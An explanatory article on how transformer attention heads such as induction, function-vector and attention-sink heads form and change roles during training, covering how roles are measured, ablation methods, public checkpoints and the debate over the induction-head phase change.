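# How attention heads acquire and change their roles during training

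## Attention heads, their roles, and how a role is measured at a checkpoint

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. While the model processes one token, each attention head selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current position. A small model has a few dozen heads, and a mid-sized one has about a thousand.

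Training starts from random weights, so the heads in a layer at first differ only by chance. By the end, some repeat phrases from earlier in the text, some complete stock expressions, and many attend to the first token and add little. Researchers track this change by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training, and working out each head's role at each one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count the study of how models learn as one of six orientations within mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms.

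Researchers infer a head's role at a checkpoint from a test, because the checkpoint file doesn't list it. Two reasonable tests can lead to different conclusions about the same head, so it helps to know what a head computes before looking at the tests.

### What a head computes

Heads pass information to one another through the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each position. The vector has several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores for the next token, called logits, and softmax turns these into probabilities.

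Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote the computation of a head in a form that much later work uses. Let x_i stand for the residual-stream vector at position i. The head multiplies it by one matrix to get a query, W_Q x_i, and by another to get a key, W_K x_i. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a raw score, and a softmax over all positions up to i turns these raw scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a value, W_V x_j, at every position. Its output at position i is

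h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

and the layer adds that output to the residual stream at position i.

The four matrices work in two pairs. W_Q and W_K affect only the attention weights, and only through their product. Elhage and colleagues call this part the query-key (QK) circuit, and it determines which positions the head reads from. W_V and W_O form the output-value (OV) circuit, which affects only what the head moves, given the attention weights.

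The split between the QK and OV circuits causes a visible error in transformers with a single attention layer. One head can learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes the tokens "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". But the OV circuit has no access to the attending token, so the head must also raise the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

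A second-layer head reads a residual stream that contains the first-layer heads' output, and it can use that output in its query (Q-composition), its key (K-composition) or its value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition affect where the second-layer head attends, while V-composition affects what information it moves.

K-composition produces the best-known circuit in this literature. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, some lines later, "Ada" again. A first-layer head that always attends one token back copies information about "Ada" into the residual stream at "Lovelace". A second-layer head builds its key at "Lovelace" partly from that information, while its query at the second "Ada" comes from the token "Ada". The query and key match, so the second-layer head attends to "Lovelace", and its OV circuit raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token. A one-layer model cannot do this,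 because its key at "Lovelace" would contain no information about the preceding word.

Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly two heads compose by multiplying the output matrix of the earlier head with the input matrix of the later one and dividing the size of the product by the sizes of the factors. In the two-layer model they analyzed, they reported sizeable K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads, and almost no composition of any other kind. They later corrected the diagram of these values because of a software bug. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and they named the second-layer heads induction heads.

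### The types of head

The literature sorts heads by what they do on text. These are the types that matter most for the study of training:

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Attends to the token just before the current one | In "the red door", it attends from "door" to "red" |
| Duplicate-token head | Attends from a token to its earlier occurrence | In "Ada met Tom and then Ada", it attends from the second "Ada" to the first |
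| Induction head | Attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, and predicts it again | In "Ada Lovelace wrote to Ada", it attends from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace" and raises "Lovelace" |
| Function-vector (FV) head | Outputs an encoding of the task that the examples in a prompt show | After "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", its output favours opposites, and so "dry" |
| Multigram head | Stores common token sequences, contiguous or with gaps | After "as well", it raises "as"; after "keep … in", it raises "mind" |
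| Attention sink (BOS-attractor head) | Puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever the content | From every word of a news report it attends to the opening token and adds little |

Some of these types are more similar than their names suggest. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier "Ada", and an induction head attends to the token after it. Elhage and colleagues observed that when the current token has not appeared earlier, an induction head attends to the first token and does nothing. On a short text without repetition, its attention pattern would therefore look much like that of an attention sink.

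Multigram heads are defined partly by elimination. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) first identified the heads of a two-layer model that attend systematically to the previous or current token, then the induction heads. They called all the others "multigram" heads because removing them tends to harm the prediction of common sequences, most of which are three or four tokens long.

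FV heads don't attend to a characteristic position, so researchers have to find them by intervention. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, adopted a procedure from earlier work on function vectors. They record a head's average output over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer show any task, replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The head's FV score is this rise averaged over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts each.

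### Reading the role from the attention pattern

The easiest test for most other types is to look at where the head attends. For induction, the standard test text is a repeated sequence of random tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, chose random tokens because a model can predict them only from the repetition, not from anything it learned about English.

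Yin and Steinhardt's version of the induction score uses a sequence of 50 random tokens, r_1 to r_50, repeated once. At the second copy of r_i, an induction head should attend to r_(i+1), the token that came after the first copy. The score is the sum of the head's attention to that token over the 50 positions in the second half, divided by the total attention and averaged over 1,000 random sequences.

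If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right token at each of the 50 positions in the second copy, the sum is 50 × 0.8 = 40. The attention at each position adds up to 1, so the total is 50 and the score is 40/50 = 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and everything before it gives each token 1/51 at the first position of the second copy and 1/100 at the last. The sum 1/51 + 1/52 + … + 1/100 is about 0.69, and dividing by 50 gives a score of about 0.014, so the first head scores roughly 58 times as high.

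Scores are comparable across papers only if the papers use the same denominator. Including the attention of the first 50 tokens, which have nothing to match, doubles the total, so the 0.8 head would score 0.4. The top heads in Yin and Steinhardt's plots score a little under 0.5, which suggests that the plots use the larger total and that 0.5 is the practical maximum.

A score based only on attention covers the QK circuit and leaves out the OV circuit. Olsson and colleagues therefore scored heads on two properties, prefix matching (whether the head attends to the right token) and copying (whether its output raises that token's logit). In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, one head that repeats text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another scored 0.85 and 0.20, so by attention alone it is the better induction head. On ordinary text, this second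 head matched words across English, French and German, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further.

Attention weights can also mislead about how much information a head moves. When nothing matches, heads often attend to a resting position, such as the first token. The value vector there tends to be small, so even an attention weight of 0.9 on that token can move very little. Elhage and colleagues recommend multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source, which shows how large a vector the head moves from that position.

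### Reading the role from ablation

Ablation measures how much worse the model performs without the head. The researcher replaces the head's output with something uninformative and runs the model. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. If later layers have come to rely on a constant part of the output, this removes the constant too, and the model then works on a residual stream unlike any from training. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs, which keeps the constant and removes only what varied with the text. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different input. These are vectors the head really produces, but they carry information about the wrong text, so researchers average over many draws. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation and found the same overall pattern with zero ablation. Their "random" variant differs from resample ablation because it inserts the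 output of a different head.

Olsson and colleagues distinguish full ablation from pattern-preserving ablation. In a full ablation, removing one head changes what later heads attend to. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the intact model and record every attention pattern, then run it again with the head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns forced on all later heads. A previous-token head that only supplies keys to an induction head would appear to have no effect under this second method, because its whole effect passes through the attention pattern that the method holds fixed.

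Ablation can find heads that pattern scores miss. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) studied OLMoE, an open model described below, and found a head in its fourth layer that behaves as a duplicate-token head throughout training and never attends to the induction target more than uniform attention would. Removing this head at the end of training lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads from the same layer. Because the full model's accuracy on the test was only 4 to 5%, a single random control can vary by several points, so Xu compares each result with four to eight of them. The head probably matters because finding a token's earlier occurrence is a step towards finding what followed it.

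Ablation also has limitations. Two heads may do the same work, so removing only one doesn't hurt performance. Heads that score high on one function may also score high on another, so removing the "induction heads" can remove some FV heads too. Yin and Steinhardt handled this overlap by sparing the top FV heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. Earlier studies that didn't do this may have attributed effects of FV heads to induction heads. Ablation also takes a lot of compute. Olsson and colleagues tested 10,000 examples per head per checkpoint in their small models and ran no ablations on their full-scale ones.

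### Reading the role from the weights

A third approach examines the weights directly. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out a head's OV circuit into a matrix of how much attending to each token raises the score of every other token, and looked at its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's scores, which is roughly what copying means. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copy. The test doesn't require choosing a text to run it on, which is an advantage. But it is an average, so a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of particular tokens. In models with many layers, the expansion also soon has too many terms to handle.

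Wang and colleagues instead use a geometric measure, the refined local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates how complex a head's weights are from how the loss changes when those weights change slightly. The measure can distinguish heads without a prior list of types, but it doesn't show what each head does. Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values.

### How a cut-off turns a score into a type

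Scores are continuous, and Olsson and colleagues describe their measurements of induction as a continuum. Most papers still set a cutoff to get a list of induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads on each score. Xu computes a selectivity ratio, the attention on a target position divided by a baseline for the other positions, for six possible targets. Xu assigns a head to the class with its highest ratio if that ratio exceeds 30, and counts it as part of a circuit if the ratio exceeds 50 for induction heads or 100 for previous-token heads.

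A percentage cut-off fixes the length of the list in advance. The top 2% of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B is two or three heads at every checkpoint, including one from before any head has learned induction. A head can also drop off the list without its own score changing. If its score stays at 0.30 while three others climb from 0.10 to 0.40, it loses its place, and a chart of types will show a change of role in a head that has done the same thing all along. The lists also exaggerate differences between types. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models, no head appears in both the top 2% for induction and the top 2% for FV score, yet in most models the FV heads sit around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, which is between sixth and thirteenth place in a model with 128 heads.

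A fixed ratio avoids the moving list, but a small change in attention can reclassify a head near the threshold. Xu's test sequences are 256 tokens long. If the baseline is the average attention on the other positions (a flat 1/256 would cap the ratio at 256, and Xu reports values above 500), a head reaches the threshold ratio of 50 when it puts about 16% of its attention on the target. A head that drifted from 17% to 15.5% between two checkpoints would fall from a ratio of about 52 to about 47 and appear to leave the circuit. Xu does report heads that hover near the threshold.

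The choice of cut-off also affects how large the circuit looks. At the end of training, Pythia 1B has three induction heads by Xu's cut-off ratio of 50. Xu also estimated a noise floor by measuring selectivity towards randomly chosen positions, and 99% of those values fell below about 2. At the same checkpoint, 33 heads exceed that floor and so show some induction signal. The floor changed little over the five checkpoints at which Xu measured it, ranging from 1.45 to 2.08, so the cut-off means the same thing early and late in training.

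Giving each head a single label causes one more artefact. A head's induction ratio could stay at 60 across two successive checkpoints while its ratio for the first token rises from 40 to 90. A rule that picks the highest ratio would relabel it from an induction head to an attention sink, although its induction behaviour has not changed. Xu avoids this by screening every head for induction, whatever its highest-scoring class. None of these effects could account for the largest changes, such as the OLMoE head whose induction ratio Xu saw fall from 156 to 1. For smaller crossings, readers need the raw curve to judge whether a head has changed roles.

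### Two measures of learning from context

Researchers care about induction and FV heads largely because of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is already in its prompt. The term covers two measurements. One, used by Olsson and colleagues, is the difference between the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context, and the difference shows how much it gains from that context. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference. In Olsson and colleagues' models it settled at about 0.4 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm), so the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

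Few-shot accuracy is a narrower measure. It is the share of new questions a model answers correctly when the prompt includes worked examples of the task. Yin and Steinhardt used ten examples per prompt and 19 evaluation tasks.

Few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference need not move together. The token-loss difference covers every way in which earlier text helps, including plain repetition of a name. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads increased it, apparently because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. Yin and Steinhardt ablated both induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads and measured the effect on both scores. Ablating FV heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more, though the gap shrank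 with model size. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusions differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure, and it does explain much of the conflict. Any claim that a head type "drives in-context learning" therefore has to specify the measure.

### Public checkpoints and the gaps between them

Few groups can afford to train a language model of a billion parameters just to watch its heads form, so most recent work relies on projects that publish checkpoints. Pythia, a family of models trained on a mixed text collection called the Pile, has 154 checkpoints for each model size. OLMo comes from a larger training run on a corpus called DCLM. OLMoE uses DCLM too but is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative subnetworks, so that only about one billion of its seven billion parameters are active at a time. Xu lists the range available for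 the versions with about a billion active parameters:

| Model | Earliest published checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million tokens | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | 3,048 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion tokens | 5,117 billion tokens |

A model's first public checkpoint matters because induction heads form early. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads appeared between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in their own models, and they had 200 snapshots of each of the smaller ones. OLMoE's first public checkpoint comes well after that window, and Xu found that at least five heads in it already exceeded the ratio of 50. Researchers who have only the public files therefore can't observe how those heads formed.

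Checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely heads can be dated. Xu's main comparison uses about ten checkpoints per model at roughly logarithmic intervals. For Pythia 1B, it skips from step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) to step 3,000 (6.3 billion), and Xu dates the first induction heads to about 6 billion tokens. But Xu also measured step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) for the noise-floor estimate, and the most selective head there already had a ratio of 125, so the heads had formed by a third of the stated token count.

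Wide gaps between checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that are attention sinks rises from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. The interval between those two checkpoints is about half as long as Pythia's entire training run, and a steady climb across it would produce the same two numbers. Xu acknowledges that a finer grid could show a smoother or a sharper rise. Even with a finer grid, each of the three models would still come from a single training run, so a head's history in one of them may depend as much on its random starting weights as on the architecture or the data.

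## The abrupt appearance of induction heads in pretraining

Olsson and colleagues worked at Anthropic, which trains its own language models, so they could train small models and save copies as often as they liked instead of relying on public checkpoints. They reported that induction heads form within a short stretch near the start of pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In the same stretch, the model becomes much better at using its context. Most later work on how heads acquire their roles tries to explain or qualify this result.

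### The models and the two tests

The study covers 34 transformers, each from a single training run. Twelve are small models with one to six layers and twelve heads per layer. Half of these have only attention layers, and the other half also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the standard transformer blocks that process each position separately. Six "full-scale" models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest either repeat the small series on a dataset of internet books or change the architecture.

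The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, and Olsson and colleagues saved 200 snapshots of each, roughly one every 50 million tokens. For the full-scale models they had only 14 or 15 snapshots, most taken at twice the step count of the previous one.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" scores every attention head with two tests on random tokens. The prefix-matching test repeats a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measures how much attention each token gives to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. The copying test converts the head's output on 25 random tokens into logits and computes what share of the total increase goes to the token the head attends to. This share is rescaled so that −1 means the head raises only the logits of other tokens and 1 means it raises only the logit of the attended token. Both scores are averages over ten sequences. The copying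 test matters more in the larger models, because above 16 layers a few heads match prefixes well but have a negative copying score.

### What happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rises sharply early in training. Before about 2.5 billion tokens it is below 0.15 nats, so the model gives the correct token at most 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. By about 5 billion tokens the difference reaches roughly 0.4 nats, or 1.5 times as much probability, and it stays there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final difference appears between these two points. The prefix-matching scores of the heads that become induction heads also rise sharply over the same period.

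The timing is approximate. Elsewhere, the paper puts the change in the small models at 1 to 3 billion tokens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a reason to expect such variation, because it finds that the token count at which the heads form depends on the batch size and the length of the training texts.

The final score is 0.4 nats for both a 13-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that large and small models improve by about the same amount. Olsson and colleagues found this strange and left it partly unexplained. They also warned that a model can keep changing internally while its score stays flat. Prediction at position 50 keeps improving during training, so prediction at position 500 must improve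 equally to keep the difference at 0.4. Those gains are harder to find, and different heads may produce them.

The formation of induction heads is visible in the ordinary loss curve. Loss normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. While induction heads form, it falls faster again for a while, which leaves the only such bump in training. Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would barely change it. A visible bump therefore means that the model's predictions have changed on a great deal of ordinary text.

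To see how the predictions change, Olsson and colleagues chose one token in each of 10,000 texts and recorded the loss on those tokens at every snapshot. The losses at each snapshot define a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these points vary most, and plotting the points along the first two directions shows each model's path through training. The path turns sharply during the window for every model with more than one layer, but not for one-layer models.

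They also compared the losses on single tokens before and after the window, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. After the window, the model is much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that has already occurred. It is worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". An induction head would cause both changes. They acknowledge that this is only an anecdote, but they also ran a more systematic check in the small models, comparing the change in all 10,000 losses across the window with the change caused by removing each head. Removing an induction head moves the losses back towards their values before the window.

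### One-layer models and the smeared key

One-layer models never form induction heads because they have no earlier layer to supply the keys. Their token-loss difference also never rises much. This fits the idea that induction heads cause the improvement, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. In their "smeared key" models, each head h has one extra trainable number α, and the key at position j becomes a mixture of two keys:

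k_j → σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

The function σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at each position comes almost entirely from the previous token. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, the key at "Lovelace" then contains information about "Ada", so when "Ada" appears again, its query matches that key and the head attends to "Lovelace". This doesn't require an earlier head to move information about "Ada" to the "Lovelace" position.

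If induction heads are the main mechanism, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the change, and a deeper one might go through it earlier. If they are one of several large contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models with smeared keys showed the improvement, and two-layer ones showed it earlier than their controls. The paper extends the two-layer finding to larger models, but it lists no smeared-key models with more than two layers, so it offers little evidence about deep networks.

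A head with smeared keys can do more than induction. It can attend to whatever followed a particular word, such as the name after "Mrs" when the current word is "she", which would also help prediction late in a text. The experiment therefore shows that access to the preceding token is enough to produce the jump in a one-layer model, but not that literal induction accounts for all of it.

### Six lines of argument

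The wider claim in the paper is that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning, at every model size. Olsson and colleagues made six arguments for it and graded each one by type of model. They also graded a weaker claim, that induction heads contribute some of it. These are their grades for the stronger claim:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
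|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads removes in-context learning | Strong | Medium | No test |
| Some induction heads do more abstract work | No grade | No grade | Plausibility only |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Weak | No grade | No grade |
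| Large models resemble small ones | No grade | No grade | Analogy only |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The overall "medium" for large models rests on the first row, the coincidence in time.

The strongest evidence comes from the study's more than 50,000 ablations, all on small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads account for nearly all of the token-loss difference from the start of the window until the end of training. Ablations are easy to interpret in these models because the logits are close to a sum of contributions from separate heads. They are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, where the effect of one head can depend on another.

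A few heads don't fit the pattern. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head changes the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that isn't an induction head develops in the second half of training, yet removing it affects the predictions much as undoing the change in the window would. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either case.

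To study more abstract behaviour, they looked at single heads in the 40-layer model. One scores 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. They gave it lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, although only about a quarter of the lines belong to each category. This makes it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, but three selected heads are too few to establish how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

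Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported an outside replication that gives an idea of how complete the mechanical explanation is. His colleagues replaced the attention patterns in two-layer attention-only models with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token) avoided about 65% of the increase, and matching on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. The textbook description therefore missed about a quarter of the induction head's contribution, even in a tiny model.

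### Could a shared cause explain the coincidence?

The coincidence holds across many models, but these models are not fully independent, because those trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order. An unusual batch of text a few billion tokens into training would therefore affect all of them at once. The change also appeared in models trained on internet books, which counts against this explanation.

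*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) later tested the role of the data more directly. It estimated which training samples most influenced induction heads and found them spread evenly over the run, although the induction score jumped. Swapping influential samples from either earlier or later in training into the 100 steps where the heads emerge worked better than swapping in random samples. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that interval. The paper concludes that the effect of the data accumulates steadily until it reaches a threshold, which would explain why no special text is needed when the score jumps.

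The training schedule is a second possible explanation. Olsson and colleagues say that no scheduled change coincides with the window, but the learning rate climbs over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the 1 to 3 billion range they give for the small models. This overlap can't explain why one-layer models on the same schedule show no jump, but it might affect the timing.

The most serious alternative explanation, which Olsson and colleagues raise themselves, is that the model might learn during the window how to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads would then be one result, and other heads that depend on earlier layers would appear at the same time and contribute to the improvement. A two-layer attention-only model has little room for this, and the ablations point to induction heads. The 40-layer model has 1,600 heads, and Olsson and colleagues ablated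 none of them. In later ablations of larger models, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads.

Ablations at the end of training would still leave part of the question open. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. Showing that the head's formation caused the ability to appear requires intervening on that formation, and they treat the smeared-key experiment as such an intervention. They group it with forked-run experiments, in which researchers continue training from one checkpoint in several branches that differ in a single factor. Unlike forked runs, however, the smeared-key models differ from their controls from the first step, so they could diverge in other ways before the window opens.

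A closer test would fork a run at about 2 billion tokens and feed the same data to every branch. In one branch, a mask would stop every head from attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. A control branch would mask the same number of random positions. If induction causes the improvement, the token-loss difference should stay near 0.15 nats in the first branch and rise to 0.4 in the control. If it rises to 0.4 in both, something else that develops at the same time is responsible. A rise to 0.3 in the first branch would suggest that induction accounts for part of the improvement, although the model might have found a way around the mask. Barez and colleagues cite a precedent from masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Suppressing the attention heads that track syntax in those models delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows.

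*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the weights of a small transformer with 19 numbers. Three of them grow large during training on an artificial in-context task, and together these three make up an induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the loss dropped in much the same way, and slightly sooner, so the induction head in that model doesn't need any other mechanism to form alongside it. The result doesn't establish whether the same is true in language models, because an induction head solves the artificial task, while many other ways of using context help predict ordinary text.

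### Is it a phase transition?

Olsson and colleagues call the event a "phase change" and compare it loosely to ice melting. In physics, the term implies a transition that becomes discontinuous in the limit of an infinitely large system. Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" more broadly, for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, and don't require it to be discontinuous. Using the term in this broader sense only requires evidence that the change is fast compared with what comes before and after, and whether it looks fast depends on the measure, the time axis and the spacing of the snapshots.

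A known objection to claims of sudden abilities is that scores on a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. In this form, the objection doesn't apply to the token-loss difference, which is continuous. It has more force against attention scores. If a head chooses among 100 tokens, and the raw score of the right one rises steadily above the others, which stay equal, the softmax gives the right token 7% of the attention at a lead of 2, 36% at 4, 80% at 6 and 97% at 8. Steady growth in the weights can therefore produce a steep rise in the prefix-matching score.

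The time axis changes how steep the rise looks. The small models trained for 10 billion tokens, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion fills a quarter of a linear plot. In a run of 300 billion tokens, the length of the Pythia runs, the same window would fill less than 1% of a linear plot and look like a vertical step. On a logarithmic axis from 2 million to 300 billion tokens, it is one doubling out of about 17, or 6% of the width. Olsson and colleagues plot their small models on a linear axis and most results for the full-scale ones on a logarithmic axis, so readers can't compare the steepness of the two sets of curves by eye.

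Widely spaced snapshots limit the evidence most for large models. The full-scale models, which have up to 16 layers, have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these falls inside the window, compared with about 50 for each small model. Even if the rise took the whole interval from 2.1 to 8.6 billion tokens, there would be only one snapshot partway through it, too few to tell whether the rise was steep or gradual. The snapshots are also too sparse to test whether the change gets sharper as models grow, as the analogy with physics would predict.

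More closely spaced checkpoints have since confirmed the sudden rise in one small model. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, saving it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps, because the existing checkpoints were too far apart. It then estimated how strongly learning about one token affects the loss on another. This influence jumped between tokens in repeated passages, then peaked and settled. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the jump, while other heads stayed inactive.

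A model can change abruptly even if no single head does. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually become more like induction heads, and their combined contributions produce an abrupt improvement.

Xu notes that "the induction phase transition" can refer to either the formation of the induction circuit or the later spread of attention sinks. In two billion-parameter models, Xu found that the sinks spread after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as the circuit took to form, and that the circuit reached its final size later than the 2022 window. The sinks spread suddenly in one model and gradually in the other two, so a sharp transition may be specific to a particular combination of data and architecture.

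*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked a different type of head, retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from earlier in a long text, across 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a successor to OLMo. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold to a plateau of 300 to 449. The paper uses "phase-transition-like" only as a description of this rise, because all the checkpoints come from one run and the abruptness may depend on that run's optimizer, data and learning-rate schedule. The checkpoints are on average about 86 billion tokens apart, more than 30 times the length of the window in which induction heads formed in the 2022 models.

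## How an induction circuit is assembled and what sets its timing

An induction circuit performs several computations in a row, and each one is nearly useless until the others work. Experiments on small transformers suggest that this dependence causes the sudden jump in the model's ability, and that each part would grow smoothly if the rest of the circuit were already there. The dependence also helps explain why the data and the training settings move the jump earlier or later.

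### Five steps from the prompt to the copied token

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLPs. Each prompt contains two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. For the prompt "A 0 B 1 A", the correct answer is 0. The labels change at random from one prompt to the next, so the model can't memorize which label belongs to a character and has to read it from the prompt. An induction circuit does this in five steps:

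1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the token before it.
2. The head copies information about that earlier token into the residual stream, so the position of "0" now also encodes "A".
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream. The query comes from the final "A", the key from what the first-layer head wrote, and the value from the label.
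4. The query matches the key at "0", so the second-layer head attends there.
5. The output of the second-layer head raises the score of "0".

Steps 1 and 2 make up a previous-token head, and steps 3 to 5 make up an induction head.

During training, the loss first plateaus. At this stage the model has learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the prompt, but not which one. It gives them about equal probability, so it is right half the time, compared with 20% for a guess among all five labels. Then the loss drops to nearly zero and accuracy rises to 99.99%. The model does almost as well with characters and pairs of labels that it never saw in training, which rules out memorization.

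### Training with part of the circuit already in place

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out which steps cause the plateau. They forced one or more of the steps to be perfect from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. In these runs they kept only one second-layer head, the one that had become the strongest induction head in the full model.

Singh and colleagues clamped activations because clamping weights gave misleading results. Networks with different random starting weights can store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. When they froze a first layer from a fully trained network, the second layer learned much faster if both layers came from the same random start. The frozen layer worked equally well in both cases, but with a different random start, the second layer had to learn where to read its output.

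| Steps already perfect | What the model still has to learn | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Everything except previous-token attention | Much the same |
| 1 and 2 | The induction head | Plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Value part of 3, and 5 | All of the matching, including the first layer | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
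| 1, 2, value part of 3, and 5 | Matching queries to keys in the second layer | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| 1, 2, query and key parts of 3, and 4 | Copying the label | Smooth exponential decline |

The plateau disappears only when one piece is left to learn. Singh and colleagues therefore group the five steps into three subcircuits: the previous-token head, the query-key match, and the copying of the label to the output. Most earlier work focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

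One of these clamps also makes the task slightly easier than in normal training. When Singh and colleagues supply steps 1 and 2, they feed the second layer the previous token separately from the current one, whereas an ordinary residual stream adds them together. A plateau still remains, which strengthens the case for further interacting parts inside the induction head.

Clamping can also lead to a different conclusion than analyzing saved checkpoints. Singh and colleagues gave the induction head a perfect attention pattern at each checkpoint of a normal run and measured the loss, a reasonable way to track how well the model copies labels. By this measure, copying appeared abruptly. But when they kept the pattern perfect throughout training, the model learned to copy smoothly. In a normal run, the copying subcircuit receives only a weak training signal until the head attends to the right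 label. A sudden rise in one component's score across checkpoints therefore doesn't establish that the component is hard to learn or that it caused the jump. This limits what can be concluded from public checkpoints, where clamping during training isn't possible.

The plateau can shrink even when the match is imperfect. Singh and colleagues clamped a head to put 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one, and the loss declined gradually. They also made a head attend only to the wrong label, and the model again learned without a plateau, apparently by copying both labels from the prompt and subtracting the wrong one. Attention that reliably lands on the wrong label is as informative as attention that lands on the correct one, at least when there are only two labels.

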